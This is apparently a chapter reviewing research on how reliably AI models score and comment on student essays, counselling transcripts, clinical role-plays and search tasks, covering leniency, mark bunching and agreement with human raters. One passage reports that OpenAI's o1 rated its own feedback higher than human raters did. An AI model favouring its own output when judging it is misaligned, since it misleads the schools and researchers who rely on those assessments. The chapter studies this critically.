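Besides run-to-run consistency and expert agreement, people who ask whether AI feedback is reliable may want to know whether different models agree with each other, or whether a model is generally too lenient or too harsh. Suppose a science department would give an answer about the puddle 4 out of 10, and two companies' models both give it 6 on every run. The models agree, but both are two marks too high. If a model adds two marks to every answer, the order of the class is still right and the teacher can subtract two. If it adds two marks to weak answers and takes two from strong ones, there is no simple correction.

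### Four models and eighteen counselling sessions

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) measured consistency, expert agreement and leniency on the same transcripts in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*. The transcripts came from 18 sessions in Japanese, each with ten exchanges between an AI counsellor and an AI client with a problem at work, similar in form to a role-play task. Six sessions came from GPT-4-turbo with a one-line instruction to be supportive, six from the same model with a detailed procedure, and six from Claude 3 Opus with that procedure.

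Fifteen counselling experts, most with at least ten years of experience, rated the sessions without knowing which counsellor was which. Each session got eight to ten expert ratings on five scales from 1 to 5. The scales were based on motivational interviewing, a method in which the counsellor helps clients find their own reasons to change. They covered drawing out those reasons, responding well when the client argues for staying the same, partnership, empathy and overall quality. In the summer of 2026, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 each scored every session three times on the same scales.

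Run-to-run consistency, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), ranged from 0.33 to 0.96 and depended heavily on the scale. Every model had an ICC of at least 0.84 for empathy, partnership and drawing out reasons to change. ICCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.82 for overall quality and from 0.33 to 0.66 for responding to resistance.

The ICCs for resistance are probably low because the sessions got nearly the same scores, which lowers an ICC even when the noise between runs is small. The AI clients hardly ever resisted, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave a 4 on this scale in all 18 of its ratings of the one-line counsellor. Those ratings were the same in every run, but they didn't distinguish one session from another.

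All four models rated overall quality more leniently than the experts did, by 1.17 points for Claude Opus 4.8, 1.37 for Fable 5, 1.53 for GPT-5.5 and 1.93 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These are large gaps on a five-point scale. The models were also lenient on responding to resistance, by 0.93 to 1.50 points. They differed on other scales. Claude Opus 4.8 was, on average, within a tenth of a point of the experts for partnership and for drawing out reasons to change.

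The average overall scores for each type of counsellor show that subtracting a fixed amount would not fix the problem:

| Counsellor | Experts | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, one-line instruction | 2.39 | 4.61 | 4.72 | 4.03 | 4.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo, detailed procedure | 3.22 | 4.14 | 4.92 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Claude 3 Opus, detailed procedure | 3.25 | 4.69 | 5.00 | 4.36 | 4.53 |

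The experts judged GPT-4-turbo clearly better with the detailed procedure. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 scored it about half a point lower with the procedure than without it, Claude Opus 4.8 scored the two almost the same, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave nearly everything close to full marks. On the partnership scale, all four models matched the experts in scoring it much higher with the procedure. The models' scores therefore reflected differences in quality when the question was specific, but mostly did not when it asked for a general impression.

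The reasons the models gave with their scores suggest why. The models often credited respectful wording, an orderly conversation and quick progress to a plan. The experts criticised early advice and shallow responses to emotion, which can easily occur in a polite and orderly conversation.

The experts agreed poorly with one another. The ICC for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of the scales and only 0.03 for responding to resistance. By the standard formula, the mean of nine such experts would have an ICC of roughly 0.7 to 0.75 on the four better scales, but only about 0.2 on resistance. The panel is therefore a reasonable benchmark for overall quality, which one expert would not have been.

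The 0.9 comes from comparing a model with itself and the 0.25 from comparing different experts, so the higher figure doesn't show that the models are more reliable than the experts. A fair comparison would need the same expert to rate the same session twice, which the researchers didn't ask anyone to do.

There are other reasons to be cautious about this study. It covered only eighteen sessions, none with a student. The experts rated the naturalness of the AI clients at 4.65 out of 10, and a real student interviewing a real person would produce a messier transcript. The experts had no shared training in applying the scales, and some were co-authors of the paper. The exact size of the leniency will not carry over to a classroom, but I expect the separation between consistency and correctness will, because it also appears in student work.

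### Leniency and bunching in student essays

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether students could use a chatbot to find out how good a draft was. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, they took 50 essays of about 1,500 words by first-year bioscience students at a British university. They compared the original marker's marks on seven criteria with marks from two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant.

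GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.1 Instant each marked 15 of the essays five times. GPT-4o was very consistent, with an ICC of 0.97 on the overall mark and at least 0.84 on every criterion. GPT-5.1 Instant was less consistent, with an ICC of 0.82 overall and as low as 0.50 on one criterion. Repeated marks on a single criterion typically varied by about five points out of 100.

Depending on the version and the prompt, the average overall mark ranged from 3.6 marks below the human average of 66 to 7.3 above it, and seven of the eight combinations gave a higher average than the human markers. The gaps were much larger for individual essays. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reported a gap of 40 marks in one case, but in the original paper that gap is for a single criterion, organisation. On the overall mark, the largest gap in either direction was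 24, which is more than two degree classes.

The main problem was bunching, where a marker gives nearly everything a middling mark. Kay and colleagues estimate that the models would give a borderline essay with a human mark of 50 about 16 marks more, and an outstanding essay with a human mark of 80 about 13 fewer. Both essays would then have decent marks, of about 66 and 67.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report from a Cambridge-led project that tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays from three British universities. On a measure where 1 means a model preserved all of the spread in human marks, the results ran from 0.47 to 0.82. The researchers tried 27 versions of the prompt, and in some they told the model about its tendency to bunch marks and asked it to correct for this, but even the best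 versions produced bunched marks.

Even a perfect marker's marks would be somewhat more bunched than a human's, because human marks contain luck. An essay that got 80 from one person probably got slightly more than it deserved. If a human marker's ICC were 0.6, the true quality of the essays would have only about 77% of the spread of that person's marks. So the bunching in the best OpRaise results may not reflect a fault in the model. Luck in human marking can't explain the worst results, or two essays 30 marks apart ending up within a mark of each other.

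Bunching scores together in final grades is unfair to the best students and generous to the weakest. In formative assessment, it also risks giving weak and strong students similar advice. For example, one student might write that a puddle boils away, while another explains that faster particles escape from the surface at any temperature. If both answers get level 3 out of 4, both students are likely to get feedback like "good explanation, now add more detail". But the first student needed to hear that the main idea was wrong, and the second needed a harder question, such as why the puddle dries faster on a windy day.

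Both teams studied marks, so bunching in comments is a risk rather than a finding. A model could give two essays the same number and still write very different comments. Teachers can also tell the software to leave out the number, which is usually a good idea in formative work. But if a system chooses a level first and bases its comments on it, as many rubric-based systems do, the comments will be bunched too.

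### Why a second chatbot is a poor second opinion

The OpRaise team also had each model mark 100 essays again over five days. Gemini 3 Flash gave an identical mark 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The three models also agreed closely with each other (ICC 0.91). Agreement with the human markers was far lower. Even after the researchers combined the three models to get the best result, weighted kappa was 0.61 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.33 at Manchester Metropolitan.

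These figures suggest that if ChatGPT gives a student's draft 64 and Claude gives it 65, the second mark is much weaker confirmation of the first than the student might reasonably think. The models have similar biases, so some of their agreement comes from making the same mistakes. OpRaise found, for instance, that they gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with a wider vocabulary, although these features had almost no relationship with the human marks.

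At Cambridge, the models came close to the agreement expected between two human markers, but they did not at the other two universities. This supports Casabianca and colleagues' point that evidence about one use may not hold for another.

Models can agree on scores and still give different advice. After the scoring, Kiuchi and colleagues had each model suggest improvements to the counselling. Claude Opus 4.8 most often recommended deeper reflection of what the client meant. Gemini 3.5 Flash tended to suggest affirming the client and rewording questions, while GPT-5.5 more often proposed summaries. All of these suggestions might be sensible, but the advice a student received would depend on which software the college had bought.

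The tools teachers actually use are probably less consistent than the near-perfect repeatability in the OpRaise tests suggests. Those tests used a direct connection to the models with the randomness set to zero, which the ordinary chat window does not allow. Kay and colleagues used the ordinary website and got more variation. Hedlund, in *Bias Bytes Special Edition*, describes an informal test of several chatbots in which marks for the same work changed between runs, and some models were consistently harsher than others.

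### What a detailed rubric changes

*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a writing tool built around a rubric. The tool gives a draft a level on each criterion, and the writer can click on a level to see why the draft got it, why it did not get a higher one, and an edit that would reach the higher level. The overall score is a weighted sum of the levels. With four criteria weighted 25, 20, 30 and 25, and levels of 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, the score is (75 + 40 + 90 + 75) / 5 = 56.

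Two experienced English tutors marked 96 short essays to check the scoring. When GPT-4.1 scored the essays criterion by criterion with the rubric, its total scores agreed with the tutors' scores at a weighted kappa of 0.88. When it gave a single overall score with no rubric, kappa was 0.76. This fits the counselling results, where the models did worst when asked for a general impression. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the wording of the rubric and how much from scoring the criteria separately.

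The 0.88 is for the total score, but formative feedback depends on the separate criteria, where kappa was 0.73 for language use, 0.66 for vocabulary, 0.58 for organisation and 0.53 for content. Errors on different criteria partly cancel when they are added up, so agreement on the total can look excellent even when agreement on the criteria is mediocre. Agreement was lowest on content, the criterion a science or history teacher cares about most.

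Bai and colleagues also ran the same rubric five times on each of 640 essays by learners of English. Consistency was very high (0.95, where 1 is perfect), and an essay's total typically varied by less than two marks out of 100. But kappa with the experts who had originally scored those essays was 0.68, well below the 0.88 for the 96 essays. The two tests used different essays and different experts, and the 96 essays may have varied more in quality, which tends to raise kappa. Both figures should be reported together.

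A better rubric does not fix bunching either. The OpRaise team tested models with no rubric, with a summary of the grade boundaries and with the full rubric, and even the best combination reached only the modest agreement reported above. Kay and colleagues gave the model examples with human marks, then examples with marks and comments, but the gains were small and inconsistent. They suspect that part of the problem is rubrics whose levels differ by a single word, such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding". An experienced marker understands the difference, but the words alone give a model little information. A criterion such as "Explains why evaporation happens below boiling point" would be easier to apply.

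In the same study, marking essays one after another in the same chat, with only the rubric, produced the highest marks and the worst bunching of marks. The researchers could not explain why. A teacher can avoid the problem by starting a new chat for each piece of work.

### Human comments vary more than the model's

All of these comparisons treat human judgement as the standard, and the counselling experts show how uneven it can be. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) examined comments on 90 answers in which introductory programming students explained in plain English what a piece of code does. Nine teaching assistants each commented on 30 answers, with no time limit, and OpenAI's o1 model commented on all 90. Three of the researchers then scored every comment without knowing who or what had written it.

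A comment could earn up to two points for each of five things: recognising what the student got right, identifying a mistake, giving useful guidance, not giving away the answer, and sounding like a person talking to the student. In the researchers' experience, a comment with 8 or more out of 10 was generally acceptable. The model's comments reached that level 79% of the time and the teaching assistants' comments 62%.

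The best teaching assistant averaged 9.63, above the model's 8.50. One other assistant scored above the model, and the weakest averaged 5.97. Every assistant, including the weakest, sometimes wrote a better comment than the model. Longer comments tended to score higher, but the assistant who wrote the longest comments scored below the model. Experience in the course made no visible difference to scores.

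The quality of a student's feedback depends a lot on who marks the work. Replacing a course's best assistant with o1 would make feedback worse, but replacing its weakest would make it considerably better. o1 dates from 2024, so a current model might do better. The assistants also knew they were in a study and had as much time as they wanted, so ordinary comments in a busy week are probably worse than these.

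"Consistent" here means that quality varied little from one student to the next. The researchers collected one comment from the model for each answer, so the results don't show whether the model would have given the same advice on the same answer a second time.

Chen and colleagues also had o1 score all the comments. It rated its own comments higher, and the assistants' comments lower, than the human raters did. This is a serious problem for research, because many researchers use a model to judge feedback that a model wrote. Bai and colleagues used model-written scores to report that people revised essays better with their tool, so their check against human tutors matters. A school that asks a chatbot to judge its own feedback is likely to get an overly favourable answer.

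### What a teacher can test in an hour

A teacher can find the worst of these problems with ten short pieces of work, including two or three weak ones and two or three strong ones, because bunching won't show in a sample of average work. The teacher removes the names and judges each piece on one important criterion before looking at any AI output, then runs each piece three times with the same prompt, in a new chat each time. The thirty runs take about half an hour. The whole check should take no more than an hour with paragraph-length explanations, but longer with long essays.

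Here is an invented set of results on a four-level criterion:

| Piece | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| AI, run 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI, run 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI, run 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The AI gave seven of the ten pieces the same level in all three runs. Taking the middle of the three runs for each piece, its average was only slightly higher than the teacher's (2.8 against 2.5), but the two agreed on just four pieces, and the AI gave almost everything a 3. Piece A is the most worrying case. The teacher thought it showed no understanding, but the AI rated it fairly good every time, so running it again would not have exposed the error.

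The teacher should also compare the three comments on each piece and check whether they give the student the same next step, even if the wording differs. If the advice in one run is to correct the idea of boiling and in another to add a diagram, it depends partly on chance, even if the level is the same. When the teacher's judgement differs from the system's, it helps to show the piece to a colleague before concluding that the software is wrong.

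Three runs will miss some instability. If a system gives the wrong one of two verdicts one time in five, all three runs will match about 52% of the time, and the teacher won't notice the problem on that piece. Ten pieces are also too few to show that a system is safe. Even if none of the ten verdicts changed between runs, the share of all work with unstable verdicts could still be as high as about a quarter. The test is much better at ruling a system out. If three of the ten go badly wrong, there is little point in trying it on the other 140.

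## Feedback on role-play

The ten-piece check works for puddle explanations because everything the student produced is on the page. In a role-play task, the work is a conversation, and a transcript leaves some of it out. Most systems transcribe the student's speech, give the transcript to a language model and send back comments on the transcript.

### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose a medical student says "I'm sorry, this must be hard to hear" to a patient whose cancer has come back. This may be the right thing to say after a few seconds' pause, but it cuts the patient off if the student says it immediately, over the start of the patient's question. Both conversations could produce the same transcript, which would also leave out the patient's facial expression and whether the student's voice was flat or hurried.

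A transcript of a role-play captures only part of how the student responds to the other person. It shows whether the student followed up a hint, but not whether they saw the patient look away and chose to stop. Essays don't involve this kind of live response. Transcription can also change the words, for example by dropping a false start, which may make a stumbling sentence look confident.

Software can measure some of what the text omits, but judging those signals is harder. *MITHOS* (2024) describes a simulation in which teachers practise handling classroom conflict while the system tracks signals such as eye contact with the virtual students. Its developers thought empathy was too complex for a fully automated system to assess, so they left the feedback on warmth to human experts, who could consult the measurements. *AI-Based Feedback in Counselling Competence Training of Prospective Teachers*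 (2025) reports an attempt to predict expert ratings from measured features of practice conversations. The predictions were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common rating. The sample was small, so even that advantage is uncertain.

### SOPHIE and conversations about serious illness

The best evidence on how much a model can judge from the words comes from SOPHIE, a simulated patient developed at the University of Rochester. It trains clinicians in three skills for talking about serious illness: finding out what the patient wants and involving them in decisions ("Empower"), giving the news clearly ("Be Explicit"), and acknowledging the patient's feelings ("Empathize").

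Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care*, tested the first version of SOPHIE in a randomized trial with 51 healthcare students and practitioners. Everyone first had a video call with an actor playing a patient with incurable cancer. Then, for up to 30 minutes, 26 had three short spoken conversations with SOPHIE, each followed by AI feedback on one skill, while the other 25 read a paper about the same skills. Afterwards, everyone talked to the same actor again, now playing a different patient. The actor and four other raters scored each conversation, and those four did not know who had used SOPHIE or which conversation came first.

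| Group | Score before (0 to 1) | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a paper | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Practised with SOPHIE | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

The difference in gains is large (an effect size of 0.92), but the SOPHIE group started lower and the two groups finished almost level. People who score low the first time tend to do better the second time, whatever happens in between. After allowing for the starting gap, SOPHIE's advantage would be between 0.02 and 0.09. For Empower, where the gap was widest, the researchers repeated the analysis using only people whose starting scores overlapped, and the SOPHIE group still gained more (0.16 against 0.08). The benefit is probably real, but smaller than an effect size of 0.92.

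This trial tested people on a new task, with a human partner and no AI help, which studies of AI feedback seldom do. The improvement is therefore a learning gain, though it was measured within the same hour. The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the feedback, because the control group had neither feedback nor the chance to practise aloud.

The first version still needed people to run it and rate the conversations. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) presents SOPHIE 2.0, in which a clinician chooses one of 24 scenarios in a web browser and talks to an AI patient with a face and a voice. A language model then comments on the three skills, and another scores them.

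To choose a model for scoring, the researchers gave ten versions of OpenAI's models transcripts of the recordings from the earlier trial, along with the human raters' rubric. They chose GPT-5.4 on a low reasoning setting, which had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.746 with the average of the human raters. The human raters' ICCs, each calculated against the average of the other raters, ranged from 0.596 to 0.780. The model's ICC was higher than those of all but one human rater, even though it had only the transcripts, while the raters had watched the conversation or taken part in it.

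So the words alone account for much of what these raters responded to. But the figure is for a whole group, most of whom probably sound about as caring as their words. It is less reassuring about a student who recites the right phrases in a bored voice, or one whose clumsy sentence came across as kind.

Two choices in the analysis also make the model look slightly better than it is. The researchers picked the best of ten candidates and then measured its agreement on the same conversations. They rescaled each human rater's scores to a common range, which hides differences between strict and lenient raters and makes the comparison a weak test of leniency. Kiuchi and colleagues found that fault in models' ratings of counselling.

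Agreement also varied a lot by skill. The model's scores correlated with the human average at 0.799 for Empower and 0.670 for Empathize, but only 0.426 for Be Explicit, where the two sets of scores shared about 18% of their variation. This is odd, since clarity seems the easiest of the three to judge from a transcript, and Hasan and colleagues don't know the reason. The older GPT-4.1 correlated better with the human average on this skill (0.598), although it was not the best model overall. A clinician whose only criticism from SOPHIE is that they were unclear should ask a colleague before changing much.

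Hasan and colleagues then had 59 people, mostly practising clinicians, complete two conversations of up to ten minutes, each followed by feedback. Another 32 filled in the first survey but did not finish. The average score the model gave rose from 0.403 in the first conversation to 0.471 in the second. Scores for Empower and Empathize went up, while the score for Be Explicit hardly changed (a gain of 0.014).

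The study had no control group, and Hasan and colleagues say they cannot credit the rise to training or feedback. People may have got used to the software or picked an easier scenario the second time. In the earlier trial, people who only read a paper gained 0.06 between their two conversations. A rise of 0.07 is therefore about what one might expect without any AI feedback, although the scores are not strictly comparable because humans gave one set and a model gave the other.

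The researchers checked the scores, but not the comments, against human judgement. In the survey, 83% of participants called the feedback helpful, but that does not show it was right. A model could correctly score a doctor low on empathy and then suggest a sentence that would make a frightened patient feel worse. Human assessment of the comments would help catch such errors. *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) evaluates both the written comments and the scores, though with only 12 student encounters.

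The scores have also been checked on only a narrow range of conversations. Every human rating came from the earlier trial, in which actors played patients with incurable cancer. SOPHIE 2.0 uses AI patients and also covers heart disease, newborn babies and dentistry. The ICC of 0.746 applies only to conversations about terminal illness, and being explicit in those is a different skill from being explicit with someone who needs a filling.

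### Practice with and without feedback

In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) made the comparison missing from the SOPHIE trial by randomly assigning people to practise with or without AI feedback. The 94 participants had some background in fields such as psychology or social work but less than a year of counselling experience. Each had three typed conversations with different AI patients: a ten-minute baseline, twenty minutes of practice and a ten-minute final test. Those with feedback could see what was good about each message they had sent, what to improve and another way to put it.

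The researchers then used trained classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to label each message in the first and last conversations. The table gives the change in percentage points. A reflection is a message that restates what the client has just said or implied.

| Share of messages with | Practice only | Practice and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 | +3.7 |
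| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 |

People who practised without feedback became less empathetic. The 15-point gap in empathy is the only difference between the groups that is clearly more than chance. Both groups gave fewer poor suggestions, so feedback did not cause that improvement.

Louie and colleagues think the AI patients' behavior explains both results. They had instructed the patients to resist advice, so people learned to give less of it. But the patients reacted much the same to empathetic and cold messages, so people without feedback had no reason to keep trying to be empathetic. The patient in the final test was also less forthcoming, which drew more fact-finding questions. Although the practice-only group became less empathetic, their confidence in their listening skills rose by about a third of a point on an eight-point scale.

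The study's main weakness is how the researchers measured empathy. They trained the classifiers largely on the same expert annotations as the feedback model. People who received feedback may therefore have learned what those annotators counted as empathy, and human judges might see a smaller gain. The final test was also a typed chat with an AI patient, so it gives little evidence of how these people would talk to a client in person.

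Most participants liked the feedback (76% found it constructive and helpful), but some had complaints. One received criticism on six of seven messages and felt that nothing would ever be right. Others found that one comment contradicted the last, or were criticised for assuming something the patient had told them outright. A participant with experience in addiction work objected to the emphasis on empathy with a veteran who wanted access to his children. This participant thought the children's safety should come first and would have called child protection services. The feedback model was trained to judge individual messages against a list of counselling skills, and it could rate each message fairly while missing the most important issue in the conversation.

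### When the simulated partner is too agreeable

A trainee counsellor might hear that a client drinks every evening and immediately suggest cutting down to weekends. This is a classic mistake, and many real clients would change the subject, or agree and never come back. An AI client is likely to thank the trainee and promise to start on Saturday, so the trainee has no way of knowing that the suggestion was a mistake. A model reading the transcript may also fail to flag it, because the conversation is polite and quickly reaches a plan, and Kiuchi and colleagues found that models tend to reward such conversations.

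This problem is separate from the accuracy of the feedback. If the partner volunteers everything, even a perfect judge could not tell much about the student's listening skills.

Simulated clients are agreeable largely because developers train language models to cooperate. According to *Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), almost all real clients show some resistance, meaning that they avoid or cut short what the counsellor wants them to talk about. The paper argues that telling a model to be difficult produces only superficial difficulty. *PatientAct* (2026) describes a simulated client with a "resistant" style who resists whether the therapist is empathetic or dismissive. A real client might talk freely about sleeping badly but avoid talking about childhood, and open up gradually as trust grows. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) adds that many simulated clients give in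 after a few turns, which creates false signs of progress.

In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* by Sim, Lee and Choo (2025), 12 trained peer supporters chatted with a simulated client in distress, and six mental health professionals reviewed the recordings. The professionals saw supporters miss signs of distress and give advice too early. A simulated client might expose such mistakes during the chat if it pushed back, but not if it was agreeable.

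A simulated patient can seem realistic to experts and still be too easy for a student. Bossio-Botero, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment*, had five experienced clinicians each interview four virtual patients with depression. The clinicians rated the dialogue as natural in 19 of the 20 interviews. The exception was a patient who talked too much for someone severely depressed. The clinicians also tended to score the symptoms as slightly worse than the designers had intended, perhaps because the model described them more vividly than necessary. A student interviewing such a patient would get a clear account of the illness without having to work for it.

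An AI patient that resists too much is just as artificial. One participant in Louie and colleagues' study thought the AI patient was stuck in a loop of politely refusing every suggestion, and said most real people would eventually pretend to agree just to end the discussion.

Liu and colleagues tried to build a better simulated client, called ResistClient. They took real counselling conversations, found remarks likely to provoke that particular client, and had a model rewrite the client's next few replies as resistance, which produced 1,849 training sessions. They then used experts' scores of ResistClient's reasoning to train it to reason about the client's motives before answering. Experts found it much more believable than other simulated clients. The researchers tested its realism and how AI counsellors coped with it, but not whether human trainees learn more from it.

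A simpler approach is to make the partner's behaviour depend on how well the learner uses the skill. The first version of SOPHIE became more upset when the clinician failed to respond to her feelings, and the conversation ended after three failures. The clinician therefore got feedback during the conversation as well as comments afterwards.

A teacher can test a simulated partner in ten minutes by having the conversation twice, first being warm and patient, then brisk and dismissive. If the partner reveals the same things both times, it can't provide evidence about listening, and the teacher should ignore any feedback on that skill. Adding "no opportunity to show this" to the ratings "met" and "not met" also helps, because otherwise the model has to rate the student on something that never came up.

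### Taking a medical history

Medical students have to learn to ask patients about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines, allergies and family history. Much of the assessment is checking whether they asked, which a transcript records well, so AI feedback should be better on this skill than on empathy.

*AI-generated Feedback Following Social Robotic Virtual Patient Interactions and Medical Student Performance* (Borg, 2026) reports a study of 115 students at Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm. They interviewed virtual patients with joint and muscle diseases, some of whom were presented through a robot head that spoke and changed expression. After each of the five robot cases, 61 students received about a page of written AI feedback, while the other 54 completed the same cases without it. Both groups also discussed each case with a specialist, so the study tested what AI feedback adds to human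 teaching.

One model assessed the transcript against a rubric, and the comments were based on that assessment. The team had earlier compared the model's assessments of 30 dialogues with those of specialists and found 81.8% agreement (kappa = 0.68).

At the end, each student spent eight minutes with a person playing a new patient, and a specialist who did not know which group the student was in gave a mark out of 10. Students who had received AI feedback averaged 7.39 and the others 6.68. The pass mark was 6, which 96.7% of the feedback group reached, compared with 79.6% of the others.

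Most of the feedback group's 0.7-point advantage came from the general history (past illnesses, medicines, allergies and so on), where it scored 2.46 out of 3.5 and the other group scored 2.03. The groups did not clearly differ in disease-specific questions, diagnosis or communication. The system gave no feedback on diagnosis, so a gain there would have been surprising. Both groups were already near full marks for communication at the start of the interview, so there was little room to improve. The result still fits the idea that feedback from a transcript helps students remember what to ask more than it changes how they ask it.

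The study was not randomized. Whether students got feedback depended on their hospital, and the hospitals swapped conditions from week to week. The groups were similar in age and sex, but other differences between them could have affected the results. Students practised in pairs or threes with one leading, so the feedback they got was often on someone else's questions. The practice was in English and the exam in Swedish, which if anything makes the gain more impressive.

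In a smaller trial, *A Medical Large Language Model-Based System Improves History-Taking Performance Among Medical Students*, Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 50 students to train with an AI system or through traditional role-play, and report better history-taking with the system. Borg's study is more informative about feedback because both groups had the same partner, whereas Huang and Xiao's groups differed in partner, feedback and probably amount of practice.

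### Student teachers and school classrooms

Teacher training often uses a form of role-play called mixed-reality simulation, in which a student teacher faces a class of cartoon-like pupils on a large screen. In the most popular versions, according to *Mixed Reality Simulations in Teacher Education*, a hidden person controls and voices all the pupils. This avoids the problem of an AI partner that is too agreeable, but every session needs a skilled performer.

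*AI Versus Human Feedback in Mixed Reality Simulations*, by Nygren, Samuelsson and colleagues, compared feedback from experts with feedback from ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity, an AI search service, on student teachers who were using these simulations to practise teaching controversial issues. With detailed prompts, the AI feedback was often in line with the experts'. But the experts' feedback was more mixed and more nuanced, particularly about missed teaching opportunities and keeping a discussion balanced. The AI systems were also not very good at judging, from the student teachers' performance, their knowledge of the subject and of how to teach it.

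A missed opportunity is hard to spot because it leaves so little in the transcript. Suppose a pupil says in a debate on immigration that her uncle had to leave, and the student teacher says "thank you" and calls on someone else. Nothing the student teacher said is wrong, but useful feedback would point out the question they could have asked. To give it, the person or model has to imagine how the lesson could have gone. Nygren and colleagues recommend combining AI feedback with experts' advice. They compared the feedback itself, not what student teachers learned from it, and a student teacher might still learn more from a plain comment than a subtle one.

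Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 39 trainee mathematics teachers either AI or teacher feedback on simulated lessons. Both kinds raised the trainees' confidence in their own teaching, but confidence is a poor measure of skill, as Louie and colleagues found with their practice-only group.

All of this evidence comes from adults training for or working in a profession, most of them in health care or counselling. It only weakly supports giving school pupils AI feedback on role-play, and pupils' tasks differ in important ways from those studied.

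When a thirteen-year-old orders a meal in French, the teacher wants to know how well the pupil pronounces the words, how much they hesitate and whether they can recover after misunderstanding the waiter. A transcript leaves out the pronunciation, and speech recognition may turn a badly pronounced word into the correct one. An AI waiter that understands everything takes away the need to recover. AI is safer to use for feedback on vocabulary and grammar, if the teacher checks a few transcripts against the recordings.

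A history class might have a pupil play a mill owner in the 1830s who opposes limits on child labour. To do well, the pupil must argue effectively for a position that is now repugnant. The feedback has to separate the pupil's knowledge of the period from the character's opinions, and a comment urging the mill owner to consider the children's feelings would miss the purpose of the task. The rubric should therefore contain specific criteria that can be checked in a transcript, such as whether the pupil used arguments that mill owners made at the time.

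Role-plays also often involve several pupils. If the software mixes up the speakers, one pupil will get comments on what another said, so even excellent judgement by the model might not help either of them.

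## Feedback on search and the judging of sources

The text a model receives from a search task, like a role-play transcript, leaves out much of what the student did. The transcript at least records the conversation, but a finished answer to a search task may not show any of the search.

### The evidence each part needs

Researchers call the skill behind these tasks critical online reasoning, which consists of finding sources, judging their reliability, and reasoning from them in writing. A student can be good at one part and bad at another, and each part leaves different evidence.

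| Part of the task | A typical weakness | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | Typing in the question once and opening the top result | Search terms, the results on offer, pages opened and time on each |
| Judging reliability | Trusting a page because it looks professional | The student's rating of each source, with reasons, and who runs the page |
| Reasoning in writing | Ignoring a conflict between two sources | The written answer, with the sources beside it |

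The simplest way to find out what students thought of the pages they opened is to ask them, because a log doesn't show it. In *Teaching sourcing during online inquiry*, Hämäläinen, Kiili and colleagues (2022) asked Finnish students what made each page they chose credible and what might weaken its credibility, then counted whether they had considered the author, the motives behind the page and the publisher. Agreement between raters was good (kappa = 0.75), and even better (0.92) for counting how often students put source information, such as the name of a health agency, in their search terms. People can therefore assess the early parts of a search fairly consistently if they have the evidence.

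### Scoring the written answer

Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (AES means automated essay scoring), tested whether models could replace human raters on the written part of a search task. They used 631 answers in German by university students, mostly of economics and medicine. The answers came from an earlier project that gave the students a scenario and let them search the web. One task asked for arguments for and against using personalised nudges to save energy, and another concerned a toddler with an ear infection. Answers were meant to be at most 250 words in economics and 300 in medicine.

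Between two and five trained raters had scored each answer. Most criteria were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer reached a clear conclusion or named the most likely diagnosis. The eight tasks had 103 criteria in total, including an overall score for each task that averaged its other scores.

Baumartz and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models in 523 combinations of model and prompt. Anyone can download and run these models, so the students' answers never had to leave the researchers' own computers. Some prompts contained little more than the task and the criteria, others added a transcript of the raters' training meeting, and others asked about one criterion at a time.

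The raters often disagreed, and no answer had an agreed correct score. The researchers therefore tested whether the panel would agree less if a model replaced one rater. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but works with any number of raters. For 91 of the 103 criteria, the best combination of model and prompt did not lower the panel's agreement. When models replaced two raters, this was true for 93 criteria, partly because models tend to agree with each other.

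They also used the alternative annotator test, which checks whether a model matches the rest of the panel about as well as a human member does. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara have rated the same answers. The researchers set Anna's ratings aside and check, for each answer, whether Anna or the model came closer to Ben and Clara. If Anna does at least as well as the model on 85% of answers, and the model does at least as well as Anna on 80%, the model is 5 points behind. The researchers allowed a gap of up to 15 points because the model costs less than a trained person, so the model counts as beating Anna if there are enough answers to rule out luck. They then do the same for Ben and Clara. A model passes if it beats at least half of the raters, which here means two of the three.

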